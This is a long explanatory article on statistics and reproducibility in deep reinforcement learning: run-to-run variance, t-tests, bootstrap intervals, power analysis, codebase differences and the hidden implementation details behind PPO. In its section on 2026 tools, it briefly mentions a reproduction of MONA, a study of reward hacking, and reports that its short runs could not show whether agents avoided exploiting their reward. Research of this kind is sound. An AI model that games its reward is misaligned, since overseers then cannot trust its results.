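| 30% (Irpan's pendulum) | 3.3 | 2.7% | 3 |
| 67% (Rahtz's dot) | 1.5 | 30% | 8 |

Three failures in a row on Irpan's pendulum are fairly strong evidence of a bug. On Rahtz's dot, correct code fails three times in a row 30% of the time, so three failures there are about as strong evidence of a bug as a single failure on the pendulum. If Pong were as unreliable as the dot, the eight runs would take more than three days one after another.

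Debugging is harder still in practice, because many bugs don't make every run fail. If a bug lowers the success rate from 70% to 40% and the programmer runs the correct and broken versions three times each, the broken one does at least as well 35% of the time. With ten runs each, this still happens 12% of the time.

Luck can also make a useless change look like a fix. Suppose a programmer's code is correct but works only one time in three. After repeated failures, the programmer makes three changes that have no effect and tries each one once. There is a 70% chance that at least one of these runs will succeed, and the programmer will probably credit the change. The next failure will then look like a new bug.

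Reusing the random seed doesn't solve this. After almost any change to the code, the agent acts a little differently, so it sees different data and the new run soon diverges from the old one.

Some tasks are useless for finding bugs because correct code always fails on them. *RLDISCOVER* (2026), a project in which language models devise new reinforcement learning algorithms, includes a version of Mountain Car, the task with the car in the valley. The baseline, an existing algorithm, failed in all ten runs. Because $f$ is 1 for that algorithm, a failure doesn't change the odds of a bug. The new algorithm still failed in two of ten runs.

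### The advice that followed

TRPO's first author, John Schulman, gave a talk in August 2017, "The Nuts and Bolts of Deep RL Research". According to *DeepRLHacks*, an audience member's notes, he recommended testing new algorithms on Pendulum. Its state is an angle and a speed, so a programmer can plot the agent's learned values and see whether they look reasonable. He also advised getting to know a few environments very well. He used the Hopper because he knew how quickly an agent should learn it and could spot odd behaviour.

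He also warned against mistaking noise for progress. His example was a graph of the same algorithm run with different random seeds on seven tasks. It looked like a comparison of three algorithms, one of which seemed to be the best.

Much of Schulman's other advice avoids the problem of luck by measuring something besides the score, since a single run yields thousands of these measurements but only one final success or failure. One is the policy's entropy, or how random its choices are. If entropy falls too fast, the agent has stopped exploring, and a programmer can see this well before it shows in the returns. Rahtz, who recommends the talk, found entropy much more sensitive than the reward per episode. Schulman also suggested checking how far each update moves the policy and how well the agent predicts its own returns.

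Schulman's list includes the rule that Rahtz broke, which is to scale every observation to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Rahtz knew to normalise the frames, but did so for only one of his two training loops. Schulman said to scale rewards without shifting them, because adding a constant to every step's reward changes the agent's incentive to stay alive. A reward of +1 per step encourages it to prolong the episode, and −1 encourages it to end the episode. Christiano and colleagues had to shift their rewards because the human choices didn't determine the level of the rewards. A newcomer who applied either rule to the other situation could create a new problem.

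*Spinning Up as a Deep RL Researcher*, Achiam's guide of October 2018, tells beginners to assume there is a bug and search hard for it before adjusting hyperparameters. This amounts to assuming a high initial probability of a bug. If nine out of ten new programs contain one, a single failure on a task like Irpan's pendulum raises the probability to about 97%. The advice suits new code better than code that has already worked, such as the code from the earlier run that Rahtz repeated.

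Achiam also recommends tests that finish in under five minutes. Eight such runs take less than 40 minutes, so even an unreliable task is usable as a test. He suggests trying more than one environment, because a program with a serious bug sometimes learns one task anyway.

Rahtz's runs took so long that he learned to experiment less and think more. He sometimes went several days without starting a run, until he was confident about what the next one should test. He kept a detailed log, because he often had to connect results from weeks apart. Before each run he asked himself how surprised he would be if it failed. If the answer was "not very", he tried to work out why and fixed that first.

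Achiam and Rahtz disagree about who should write the algorithm. Achiam wants learners to write as many of the main ones as they can, and says that most fit into a few hundred lines. Rahtz advises against this when the algorithm is only one part of a larger system, because it is never clear whether the algorithm or the rest is broken. Their readers have different goals, and people have followed both recommendations. In *pong from pixels without reading pong from pixels*, a learner who had read both essays took Achiam's suggestion and wrote DQN next.

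### The same job in 2026

Programmers no longer have to write standard algorithms themselves. Stable-Baselines3 is a library of ready-made algorithms with a common interface, and CleanRL keeps each algorithm in a single readable file. These implementations include details that papers leave out. Roderick, MacGlashan and Tellex (2017), who reproduced DQN, observed in *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* that publications can't always describe every important setting and engineering detail.

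Rahtz already had some of this help, since the algorithm in his finished program is adapted from code in OpenAI's Baselines, an earlier library. The mistakes that delayed him most were in the reward predictor and in the connections between the parts, where a library of standard algorithms would not have helped.

Tools for those parts came later. In 2020 Cody Wild, working for the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, rebuilt Rahtz's program to wrap around an environment and work with any algorithm that uses the Gym interface. The code, which Rahtz and Wild published as *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, normalises the predicted rewards before passing them to the algorithm. A tutorial by Toloka, a company that sells human labelling, implements the method with imitation, a ready-made Python package.

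Someone repeating Rahtz's project in 2026 would probably start from such a package, since his program needs TensorFlow 1 and Python 3.7 or older. They would still have to connect an environment, collect the human choices and run several seeds. This looks like days or weeks of work for his three tasks, and using their own environment would take longer.

The computing would be cheap. At the prices Rahtz paid, one run of each of his three tasks costs about $17, and ten runs of each cost about $170, a fifth of his $850 bill. He spent most of that money on runs that didn't work. The same calculations should cost no more on current machines.

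Reproducing a paper is also easier when its writers release more than the text. *lm human preference details*, a later reproduction of OpenAI's work on training language models from human preferences, used the same data, settings and initial network weights as the original, and its learning curves cover ten random seeds per task.

People who write their own algorithms can still lose months. In *the last question*, a programmer describes a version of PPO in which the network chose how much random noise to add to each action, and the program then squashed the noisy action into the allowed range. The network learned to choose extreme actions because the noise and the squashing pulled them back. Training looked good throughout, but in the final test, without the noise, the actions were too aggressive. Each bug of this kind took days to find, and together they explained months of poor results.

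Even tested code can fail by chance. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) found that about 30% of PPO runs with code based on CleanRL failed on a pendulum task. But a programmer can run a tested library twenty times on a new environment and use its failure rate as $f$. Irpan and Rahtz had to judge their failures without knowing how often correct code would fail.

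Spreading the work over several machines adds another source of variation. Some processes play while another updates the network, much as the three parts of Rahtz's program ran side by side. Huang, Weng and colleagues (2024) showed in *Cleanba* that the usual arrangement can give results that are hard to reproduce even when researchers control the hyperparameters.

Programmers can now use a language model to write much of their code. This would have saved Rahtz the shortest part of the work, since debugging on the easy environment took four times as long as writing the first version. Using a model to review the code might also reveal that one of two training loops receives raw pixels, but a model can't determine from one failed run whether the failure was due to bad luck.

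*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) describes a reproduction of this kind, a study of reward hacking that used PPO from Stable-Baselines3 and was done partly in sessions with language models. Results could vary slightly even with a fixed seed, because neither Stable-Baselines3 nor PyTorch, which it runs on, is fully deterministic. Most of the pilot results came from a single seed, and training lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original. Agents trained on a learned approval signal didn't exploit their reward, but these short runs could not establish that the signal was the reason, because an agent that hasn't learned to do anything can't exploit a reward.

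## One algorithm split into two groups of five runs

In August 2017 Schulman showed his audience a graph of one algorithm that looked like a comparison of three. A month later Henderson and colleagues published a similar demonstration with a statistical test. They trained TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, changing only the random seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The average learning curves of the two groups were far apart. A t-test, which checks whether two averages differ by more than chance, gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016.

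The t value is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard error of that difference:

$$t = \frac{\bar x_1 - \bar x_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2/N + s_2^2/N}}$$

$\bar x_1$ and $\bar x_2$ are the group averages, $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations within each group, and $N$ is the number of runs per group. The p-value is the probability of a t at least this far from zero if both groups were drawn from the same distribution. Researchers usually call a difference significant when p is below 0.05.

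The result was alarming because five runs was normal at the time. Henderson and colleagues listed the number of runs behind seven well-known papers. The TRPO and DDPG papers and the benchmark by Duan and colleagues used five, the PPO paper used between three and nine, and another paper used three. The other two reported only their best runs. One of these, the paper that introduced ACKTR, a relative of TRPO, reported the best two or three. If returns follow a bell curve, averaging the best two of five runs gives a result about 0.8 standard deviations above the algorithm's true average.

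### Is the result sound?

All ten runs used the same program and settings, so the two groups differed only by chance. Henderson and colleagues wrote that variation between runs was enough to create "statistically different distributions", but both groups came from the same distribution, so the significant result was a false positive.

Ten runs of one algorithm can be divided into two groups of five in 126 ways, and on average about six of those splits will give p below 0.05. The most extreme split puts the five best runs in one group and the five worst in the other. If returns are normally distributed, this split typically gives t of about 4.2 and p of about 0.003. Anyone free to choose the split can therefore produce a graph that shows a large difference between the two groups.

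Henderson and colleagues don't say in their main text how they chose their two groups of five runs. In the supplement they describe splitting ten runs of TRPO and ten of DDPG at random, and the published split may be one of those. If it was random and the p-value is right, a split like theirs should turn up about once in 600 tries.

The reported p-value of 0.0016 is doubtful, though. In a single test of five runs against five, t = −9.09 corresponds to a p of about 0.00002. The caption describes the result as an average over the whole training curve, so the reported t and p are probably separate averages from tests at many points along it. An average of p-values is not itself a p-value, and neighbouring points on a learning curve aren't independent evidence because they come from the same agents.

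A permutation test would have been safer. The researcher picks one number per run in advance, such as the average return over the last 100 episodes, and computes the difference between the two groups' averages. The p-value is the share of the 126 ways to split the ten runs into two groups of five that give a difference at least as large. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/126, or about 0.008. Any smaller p-value from ten runs relies on an assumption about the shape of the distribution, usually that it is a bell curve.

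The experiment does show that two averages of five runs can look like two different algorithms. It doesn't show how often this happens.

In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) measured how often a t-test finds a significant difference between two groups of runs of the same algorithm. They first compared "Algo1" and "Algo2" on HalfCheetah with five runs each and got p = 0.031, then revealed that both were the same DDPG code. Next they took 42 DDPG runs, repeatedly drew two groups at random, and tested each pair. With five runs per group, the t-test gave a false alarm slightly more often than the intended 5% of the time.

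A properly run t-test on five runs per group therefore produces false positives at roughly the expected rate. Its bigger weakness is that it often misses real differences.

### What five runs can tell apart

Henderson and colleagues compared DDPG, ACKTR, TRPO and PPO on four MuJoCo tasks, with five runs of each algorithm on each task. In 12 of the 24 pairwise comparisons, the t-test gave p below 0.05. With so many tests, some false positives are likely. The simplest protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests and so lowers it from 0.05 to about 0.002. Only three of the 12 differences remain significant at that threshold: DDPG over TRPO on HalfCheetah, and PPO over both DDPG and ACKTR on Swimmer.

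The correction is strict, and some of the other nine differences are probably real, but five runs are too few to tell which. On Walker2d, for example, ACKTR's average return was 44% higher than DDPG's, but the p-value was 0.33 and the 95% interval for the improvement ran from −81% to +112%.

Success rates are just as hard to compare. Suppose one algorithm succeeds on 70% of its runs, like Irpan's pendulum agent, and a better one succeeds on 90%. If a researcher runs each five times, the worse algorithm will do at least as well as the better one 34% of the time.

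### Bootstrap intervals

One remedy is to report a range instead of a single average. Henderson and colleagues recommended the bootstrap, which estimates the range from the runs themselves. For five runs, it works like this:

1. Draw five returns at random from the five results, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Take the average of the five.
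3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Use the spread of these averages to set the ends of a 95% interval.

On HalfCheetah, this gave DDPG an average of 5,037 with an interval from 3,664 to 6,574, and PPO an average of 3,043 with an interval from 1,920 to 4,165. DDPG's average was 66% higher, but the intervals overlap, so its true lead could be much smaller.

The bootstrap assumes that the sampled runs represent all the runs the algorithm could produce, and five may be too few for that. If 30% of an algorithm's runs fail, a group of five will include no failures 17% of the time, and resampling can't add one. Colas and colleagues found that with five runs per group the bootstrap gave false alarms about 10% of the time, twice the intended rate. They advised against using it with fewer than 20 runs and preferred Welch's t-test, a version of the t-test that doesn't assume the two algorithms' results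 vary equally.

### Choosing the number of runs

Before starting a comparison, a researcher can use power analysis to estimate how many runs it needs. Power is the probability of detecting a difference of a given size if it exists, and researchers often aim for 80%.

Colas and colleagues worked through an example with two versions of DDPG on HalfCheetah. One explores by adding noise to the agent's actions, the other by adding noise to the weights of its network. In a pilot of five runs each, the first version averaged 3,523 with a standard deviation of 1,341, and the second averaged 4,905 with a standard deviation of 990. Welch's t-test gave p = 0.1, which is not significant, although the second version's average was 39% higher.

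They then calculated that the test would miss a true difference of that size, 1,382 points, 51% of the time with five runs of each version and 19% of the time with ten. When they ran each version ten times, the averages were 3,690 and 5,323, and the difference was significant on both the t-test and the bootstrap.

The calculation was slightly optimistic. The figures of 51% and 19% correspond to a one-sided test, which checks only whether the second version is better. A two-sided test, which checks for a difference in either direction, would need about 13 runs of each version for 80% power.

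A small pilot can also mislead, because five runs tend to underestimate the standard deviation. Colas and colleagues give an example that requires 17 runs per algorithm, but a researcher whose pilot underestimated the standard deviation by 40% would use only seven. They recommend at least 20 pilot runs, and more runs in the final comparison than the sample-size calculation gives.

Henderson and colleagues suggested using a bootstrap power analysis to judge whether an algorithm had been run enough times. They multiplied its returns by 1.25 and checked how often resampled data would show this 25% improvement as significant. If it rarely did, the algorithm needed more runs. Five runs were enough for TRPO on Hopper, where its returns varied little, but not in less stable cases, so they did not recommend one number of runs for all experiments.

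For success rates, the number of runs needed per algorithm is approximately

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two success rates and $\bar p$ is their average. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. For success rates of 70% and 90%, the top of the fraction is about 2.46 and the bottom is 0.04, which gives about 61.5. The researcher needs 62 runs of each algorithm, or 124 in all. At the $5 that Rahtz paid for a run of Pong, the comparison would cost $620.

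With five runs of each, a suitable exact test would detect the improvement only about 2% of the time. Detecting smaller differences takes many more runs, about 200 per algorithm to tell 80% from 90%.

### Combining many tasks

Few researchers can do 62 runs on every task, but many test on dozens of tasks. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues proposed methods for combining results across tasks. The main one is a bootstrap interval for the interquartile mean. Tanaka and Mahmood call this interval one of the most popular measures of uncertainty in the field.

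The interquartile mean is the average of the middle half of the scores from all runs. The researcher first puts the scores from every task on a common scale, for example by setting human performance to 100%. With five runs on each of 26 games, there are 130 scores, and the researcher discards roughly the lowest 32 and the highest 32 before averaging. This prevents one game with enormous scores from dominating the result, as it can with an ordinary average. The interquartile mean also uses more of the data than the median, which depends on only the middle one or two scores.

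The interval comes from a stratified bootstrap, which redraws runs separately within each game. Every redrawn set has five runs of each game, so the interval reflects luck in training rather than changes in the mix of games. The overall average is much more precise than the result for any one game because it uses all 130 runs instead of five.

Agarwal and colleagues applied their methods to Atari 100k, a benchmark that allows about two hours of play per game, and found that conclusions from single summary scores differed substantially from those of a fuller analysis. Rankings on such a benchmark need uncertainty intervals as much as rankings on HalfCheetah do.

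The interquartile mean can hide failures, however. Suppose 30 of 100 runs on one task fail. Discarding the lowest 25 and the highest 25 leaves five failures among the middle 50 runs, so the share of failures falls from 30% to 10%. If only 25 had failed, none would remain. This matters more to someone who has to rely on one trained agent than to someone who wants to know which algorithm is typically better.

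### Uncertainty about the average and variation between runs

More runs make the average more certain without making the runs more alike. The standard error of the average is

$$\text{standard error} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the individual runs. Quadrupling the number of runs halves the standard error, but $s$ describes the algorithm on that task and stays about the same.

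The table applies this to the first DDPG version in the example by Colas and colleagues, which had a pilot average of 3,523 and a standard deviation of 1,341. The calculation assumes that returns follow a bell curve and that both figures stay the same as the researcher adds runs.

| Runs | Standard error | 95% interval for the average | Range of the middle 90% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 600 | 1,858 to 5,188 | 1,317 to 5,729 |
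| 20 | 300 | 2,895 to 4,151 | 1,317 to 5,729 |
| 100 | 134 | 3,257 to 3,789 | 1,317 to 5,729 |

After 100 runs the researcher knows the average to within about 270 points, but the next run could easily be 2,000 points away from it. A narrow shaded band on a learning curve may mean only that the researcher did many runs. Choosing between algorithms requires the interval for the average, but someone who will train one agent and use it needs the range of single runs.

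Tanaka and Mahmood argue that researchers often report the first when readers need the second. They trained PPO and SAC 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks, 11 from MuJoCo and 48 from the DeepMind Control Suite. SAC (soft actor-critic) is an off-policy algorithm, like DDPG, that also rewards the agent for keeping its actions varied. Each PPO run lasted 10 million steps and each SAC run one million. Tanaka and Mahmood scored each run by its average return over all of training, so an agent that learned late got a low score even if it ended well.

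Their best illustration is the pendulum task on which about 30% of the PPO runs failed. The returns formed two clusters, with the failed runs near zero. The range within one standard deviation of the average, a common way to show spread, didn't reach the failed cluster. Irpan also reported that three in ten runs failed, but he used a different algorithm and a different pendulum task, so the close match is partly coincidence.

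The distributions were often not bell-shaped. Some were skewed, and others had two peaks. A standard normality test found significant departures from a bell curve in about 68% of the sets of 100 runs. A standard deviation therefore often gives a poor picture of the worst runs. The result doesn't make every t-test useless, because with 100 runs a normality test also detects small departures.

Tanaka and Mahmood recommend reporting the gap between the 5th and 95th percentile runs as a percentage of the range of possible scores. In their supervised learning experiments, included for comparison, this gap was at most 5%. They then measured it for four reinforcement learning algorithms on the DeepMind tasks. TD-MPC and TD-MPC2 are newer algorithms that plan with a learned model of the environment.

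| Algorithm | Steps per run | Median return (% of maximum) | Gap between 5th and 95th percentile runs (% of maximum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10 million | 29 | 29 |
| SAC | 1 million | 26 | 20 |
| TD-MPC | 500,000 | 40 | 12 |
| TD-MPC2 | 500,000 | 41 | 18 |

The median column covers 48 tasks, but the gap column covers only 21. Tanaka and Mahmood left out tasks on which at least one algorithm's 95th percentile run scored below 200 out of 1,000, because runs that all fail look very consistent. TD-MPC had the narrowest gap, but its 95th percentile run scored below 200 on 17 of the 48 tasks.

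A higher average score doesn't guarantee more consistent runs. On five Atari games, with 100 runs per game, Rainbow's median score was more than twice DQN's after the same amount of play, but the gap between its good and bad runs was only slightly narrower, at 14% compared with 17% for DQN.

### Can training itself become more consistent?

Tanaka and Mahmood also tried two small changes to the networks. One, layer normalisation, rescales the signals inside each layer to a standard range, and the other rescales the output of the last hidden layer to a fixed length. For PPO, these changes generally narrowed the spread between runs or raised the typical return, and using both together worked particularly well. For SAC, the spread mostly stayed the same or grew. The experiments used the default hyperparameters, so SAC might respond better with other settings.

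In *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) propose a method to reduce the variation between runs. It applies to SAC and similar algorithms, which keep the policy partly random and often train two critics, networks that each estimate the value of an action. The method makes the policy more random in states where the critics disagree, and less random as they come to agree. Highly random policies resemble one another, so separate runs behave more alike until their value estimates are reliable.

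On 18 continuous control tasks, this reduced the differences between the policies of separate runs by up to a factor of 100. The variance of their returns fell by only about 50%, which leaves the standard deviation about 70% as large as before. The agents also needed somewhat more experience to learn.

A single trained agent's score can also vary from game to game. In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) trained three algorithms on five Atari games with ten seeds each, then had each agent play 100 games. On Breakout, the scores of PPO agents covered nearly the whole range possible on the first level, although their average was 209 with a standard error of only 3. On Q*bert, the scores of agents trained with A2C, a policy-gradient method, formed two clusters. Their average, 2,425, fell between the clusters and was among the least common scores.

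This affects anyone who trains several agents and keeps the best, like the finance company in Irpan's last scenario. An agent with erratic scores is more likely to score highest in a short trial than a steady one with the same average. Clary and colleagues suggest testing the chosen agent again on new games, which takes far less computation than training another one.

### What a fixed seed does

A program can give different results even with the same seed, because many calculations on graphics processors are not exactly repeatable by default. In *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018) set out to make a version of DQN that would repeat exactly.

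They switched on repeatable calculations in the PyTorch library and fixed the seed for the network's initial weights. They also used separate seeded random number generators for exploration, for choosing past experience for each update, and for the random pause at the start of each game. With all of this controlled, separate runs produced identical network weights.

The same program gave different learning curves on two different computers, and updating a library could also change the results. Nagarajan and colleagues couldn't achieve exact repeatability on graphics processors with TensorFlow, the other major library. They trained five agents on Breakout for each source of randomness, allowing only that source to vary, and found that a single source could substantially change performance.

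Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026), in *GzDRL*, removed another source of randomness, the varying delays in the messages that Gazebo, a widely used robot simulator, usually exchanges with the learning program. They put the simulator and the learning program into a single process and trained PPO to make a simulated drone hover. Five runs with the same seed gave identical networks at every checkpoint and a final return of 18.43 each time. With five different seeds, the final return averaged 18.08 and had a standard deviation of 1.27, or 7%.

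Five runs with the same seed are one run repeated five times, so their standard deviation of zero doesn't measure how the algorithm behaves with another seed. A fixed seed is useful for checking someone else's result or tracing a bug, but only runs with new seeds show how much luck was involved.

### How many runs researchers use now

McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 66 papers from 2018 to 2025 that applied deep reinforcement learning to cybersecurity. Of these, 38 (58%) did not discuss repeated runs or variation between them, six addressed them partly, and 22 analysed them properly. The review covers one area of application, and researchers who develop new algorithms may do better. But McFadden and colleagues also note that deep reinforcement learning papers in general often report five runs or fewer. They ask for at least five and encourage 20 or 50 for stronger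 claims.

Even 20 runs can be too few. In one of their own experiments, McFadden and colleagues changed how an agent that searches for web security flaws sees its environment. Across 20 runs, the share of flaws it found rose from 75.2% to 85.3%, which they called a significant improvement. The 95% intervals were 59.4% to 90.9% before the change and 76.7% to 94.0% after it. A t-test based on those intervals gives a p of about 0.25, so the change may have helped, but the runs don't establish that.

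Limited computing is an obvious reason for using few runs. Tanaka and Mahmood needed 11,800 runs just for their first comparison of PPO and SAC. They acknowledge that their approach is hard to apply when one run requires a great deal of computing, as with large language models. A developer with enough computing for only one run can't tell how lucky the result was.

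## One algorithm in three codebases

Henderson and colleagues varied the codebase as well as the random seed. Researchers who propose a new method usually compare it with a known algorithm such as TRPO, and in 2017 they could choose among several codebases that implemented TRPO separately. To test whether the choice mattered, Henderson and colleagues trained three versions of TRPO and three of DDPG for two million steps, with five runs each and a policy network of two layers of 64 units.

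The versions were the original TRPO code, OpenAI's Baselines library, rllab and rllab++. Duan and colleagues released rllab with their benchmark, and rllab++ is a later extension of it. The table gives the average return and its standard error.

| Algorithm | Codebase | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | Original code | 1,939 ± 140 | 2,674 ± 227 |
| TRPO | rllab | 834 ± 317 | 1,303 ± 89 |
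| TRPO | OpenAI Baselines | 205 ± 256 | 2,828 ± 70 |
| DDPG | OpenAI Baselines | 4,198 ± 606 | 1,632 ± 459 |
| DDPG | rllab++ | 2,771 ± 535 | 593 ± 155 |
| DDPG | rllab | 1,573 ± 385 | 749 ± 271 |

On HalfCheetah, the gap between the original TRPO code and the Baselines version is about six times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap between rllab and Baselines is only 1.5 times its standard error and could be due to chance. A new method that scored 1,000 on HalfCheetah would look far better than one codebase's TRPO and far worse than another's. Researchers couldn't simply pick the best codebase either, because the Baselines version of TRPO scored lowest on HalfCheetah and highest on Hopper.

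The settings were not quite identical, however. The rllab version of TRPO could only use a linear formula to estimate values, while the Baselines version used a neural network. In their plot of the three TRPO versions, Henderson and colleagues also set the original code and rllab to collect 20,000 steps before each update, while Baselines used its default of 5,000. Over two million steps, Baselines made 400 updates and the other two made 100 each, so some of the gap comes from the settings rather than the code. Even the Baselines figure is uncertain, since TRPO averaged 1,254 on HalfCheetah in the same researchers' comparison of algorithms, apparently with the same code.

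### Larger networks and smaller rewards

Changing a single setting could reduce returns more than changing the codebase. On HalfCheetah, PPO averaged 2,201 with the small policy network and −1,180 with a larger one of 400 and 300 units. The second score is worse than the roughly 0 a cheetah would get by standing still. On Hopper, the same change reduced the return from 2,790 to 61.

Henderson and colleagues found that each update changed the larger network's policy 33.5 times as much, on average, as the smaller one's, measured by KL divergence (how far apart two probability distributions are). The larger network has more than 20 times as many weights, and PPO's optimiser, Adam, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate, whatever the gradient's size. With the learning rate unchanged, these extra movements add up to a much larger change in the agent's actions.

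PPO's clipping is supposed to prevent large policy changes, but it works only indirectly. With the settings Henderson and colleagues used, PPO makes 320 small adjustments to the network for each batch of 2,048 steps. Clipping has no effect on the first adjustment because the old and new policies are still identical. Once a good action's probability has risen to the limit, clipping removes the incentive to raise it further, but it doesn't pull back a probability that has already passed the limit.

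TRPO directly caps the KL divergence of each update. With a larger policy network, its HalfCheetah return fell only from 1,939 to 1,791 in the original code. DDPG's return rose from 4,198 to 5,579 in the Baselines code. A researcher who gave all three algorithms the larger network and adjusted nothing else would have concluded that PPO didn't work.

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best, but it can determine whether DDPG learns. Several research groups multiplied rewards by 0.1 to make training more stable. On HalfCheetah, Henderson and colleagues found that DDPG failed to learn with multipliers below 0.01. Adding layer normalisation changed the effect of the multiplier, which suggests the problem lies in how the network is trained, not in the task.

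One likely cause is the penalty that Henderson and colleagues put on large weights in DDPG's critic. If rewards are 100 times smaller, the critic's squared errors are 10,000 times smaller, but the penalty on a given weight stays the same. Training may then push the critic towards predicting almost the same value for every action, which gives the actor little to learn from. Very large rewards produce large errors and unstable updates. Returns in the Gym task HumanoidStandup can reach the millions.

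### An earlier study with different answers

A month earlier, some of the same researchers had published a similar study, *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2017). They varied the settings of TRPO and DDPG one at a time on HalfCheetah and Hopper, with five runs per setting. They took TRPO from rllab and DDPG from the code for Q-Prop, a newer algorithm.

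Duan and colleagues had used a reward multiplier of 0.1 for DDPG, and the Q-Prop paper also favoured it. Islam and colleagues found that, on HalfCheetah, DDPG did much better with unscaled rewards, and a network with layers of 400 and 300 units clearly beat two smaller ones for both DDPG and TRPO. But when Henderson and colleagues tested TRPO from the same library, it scored 738 with the large network and 834 with the small one, which is no real difference. The two studies used different activation functions and training lengths.

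They also disagreed about the best batch size for TRPO. Islam and colleagues got their best results with 25,000 steps per update, the most they tried, while Henderson and colleagues got theirs with 1,024. This is probably because the two studies held different things constant. Islam and colleagues fixed the number of training rounds, so a larger batch gave the agent more experience. Henderson and colleagues fixed the total number of steps in their main experiments, where a larger batch means fewer updates. Both results can be correct, but either could mislead a reader who took it as general advice.

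The papers that introduced Q-Prop and a related method, IPG, had compared them with TRPO using a smaller network than the one Islam and colleagues found best. Some of the reported advantage over TRPO may therefore have come from configuring TRPO poorly.

The two groups of five TRPO runs that Henderson and colleagues made famous also come from this study, which reports the same t and p values. Islam and colleagues state that they split the ten runs at random.

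### What the papers left out

In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) compared the PPO paper with the Baselines code that most people used. They found nine steps in the code that the paper omitted or barely mentioned. One limits each reward to a fixed range, usually −5 to 5 or −10 to 10.

The table lists the other eight. Its last column gives results from *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues, 2020), a much larger Google study of five simulated robot tasks.

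| Step in the code | What it does | What Andrychowicz and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| Observation normalisation | Rescales each input to mean 0 and variance 1 | Crucial on every task except Hopper |
| Observation clipping | Cuts off extreme inputs, usually beyond ±10 | Little evidence that it helps |
| Reward scaling | Divides rewards by a running measure of their spread | A related step, rescaling the value network's targets, was crucial on two tasks and harmful on Walker2d |
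| Value clipping | Limits how far a value estimate can move in one update | Harmful at every limit tried |
| Initialisation | Sets the scale of the starting weights layer by layer | Very small weights in the policy's last layer helped a great deal |
| Learning-rate annealing | Lowers the learning rate during training | Small gains, except 15% on the Ant task |
| Tanh activations | Applies an S-shaped function between layers | The best activation function they tried |
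| Gradient clipping | Caps the overall size of the gradient | A small gain |

Observation normalisation is the step that Rahtz had applied in only one of his two training loops. Reward scaling deals with the problem that DDPG had with small rewards. The code keeps a running discounted sum of rewards, $S_t$, and divides each new reward by the standard deviation of the sums so far:

$$S_t = \gamma S_{t-1} + r_t, \qquad \tilde r_t = \frac{r_t}{\mathrm{std}(S_1, \dots, S_t)}$$

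Dividing every reward by 100 also divides the numerator and denominator by 100, so the scaled reward $\tilde r_t$ stays the same.

The steps also depend on one another. The Baselines code uses the same number, typically 0.2, to limit both the change in an action's probability and the change in a value estimate. This limit allows reasonable progress if rewards are scaled so that values are around 1, but it almost stops the value network from learning if values are in the hundreds. Someone who copied value clipping but left out reward scaling could end up with a program that barely learns.

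### Where PPO's advantage came from

Engstrom and colleagues tested all 16 on/off combinations of four of the steps: value clipping, reward scaling, initialisation and learning-rate annealing. Testing all nine steps would have meant 512 combinations and needed more computing than they had. For each combination they searched for the best learning rate on two tasks, Walker2d and Humanoid, a simulated human body, using five seeds per setting. PPO reached its highest returns only with reward scaling, annealing and the special initialisation.

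To measure how much of PPO's lead over TRPO came from these steps, they then built a PPO without them and a TRPO with them, and trained at least 80 agents for each number in the table.

| Algorithm | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO without the steps | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the steps | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO as people normally use it | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |

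Ordinary PPO beats ordinary TRPO by 501 points on Walker2d, 470 on Hopper and 220 on the Humanoid. Without the steps, PPO is 56 points behind TRPO on Walker2d and only 99 points ahead on Hopper and 88 on the Humanoid. By this measure, the steps account for all of PPO's lead on Walker2d, about four fifths of it on Hopper and three fifths on the Humanoid.

Engstrom and colleagues concluded that the choice between PPO and TRPO has little effect once the steps are the same. This fits their results well on Hopper and fairly well on Walker2d, but on Humanoid, TRPO with the steps beat PPO by 28%. That gap may be due more to tuning than to TRPO itself. They searched for the best combination of steps for TRPO and added a schedule for its cap on KL divergence, but took most of PPO's steps unchanged from the Baselines code. They thank a colleague in the acknowledgements for finding a bug in their first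 versions of both algorithms.

They also removed clipping, PPO's defining feature. PPO without clipping scored 2,867 on Walker2d, 2,371 on Hopper and 831 on the Humanoid. It matched ordinary PPO on the Humanoid and came close on Hopper, but was 13% worse on Walker2d. In the original PPO paper, by contrast, the version without any limit did extremely badly on one of the seven tasks.

The settings help explain why the version without clipping did so much better here. Engstrom and colleagues retuned it, and its best learning rates were 5 to 7.5 times lower than ordinary PPO's. A low learning rate also keeps updates small, so it can partly replace clipping. This suggests that PPO needs some limit on its updates, and that clipping is one of several ways to provide it.

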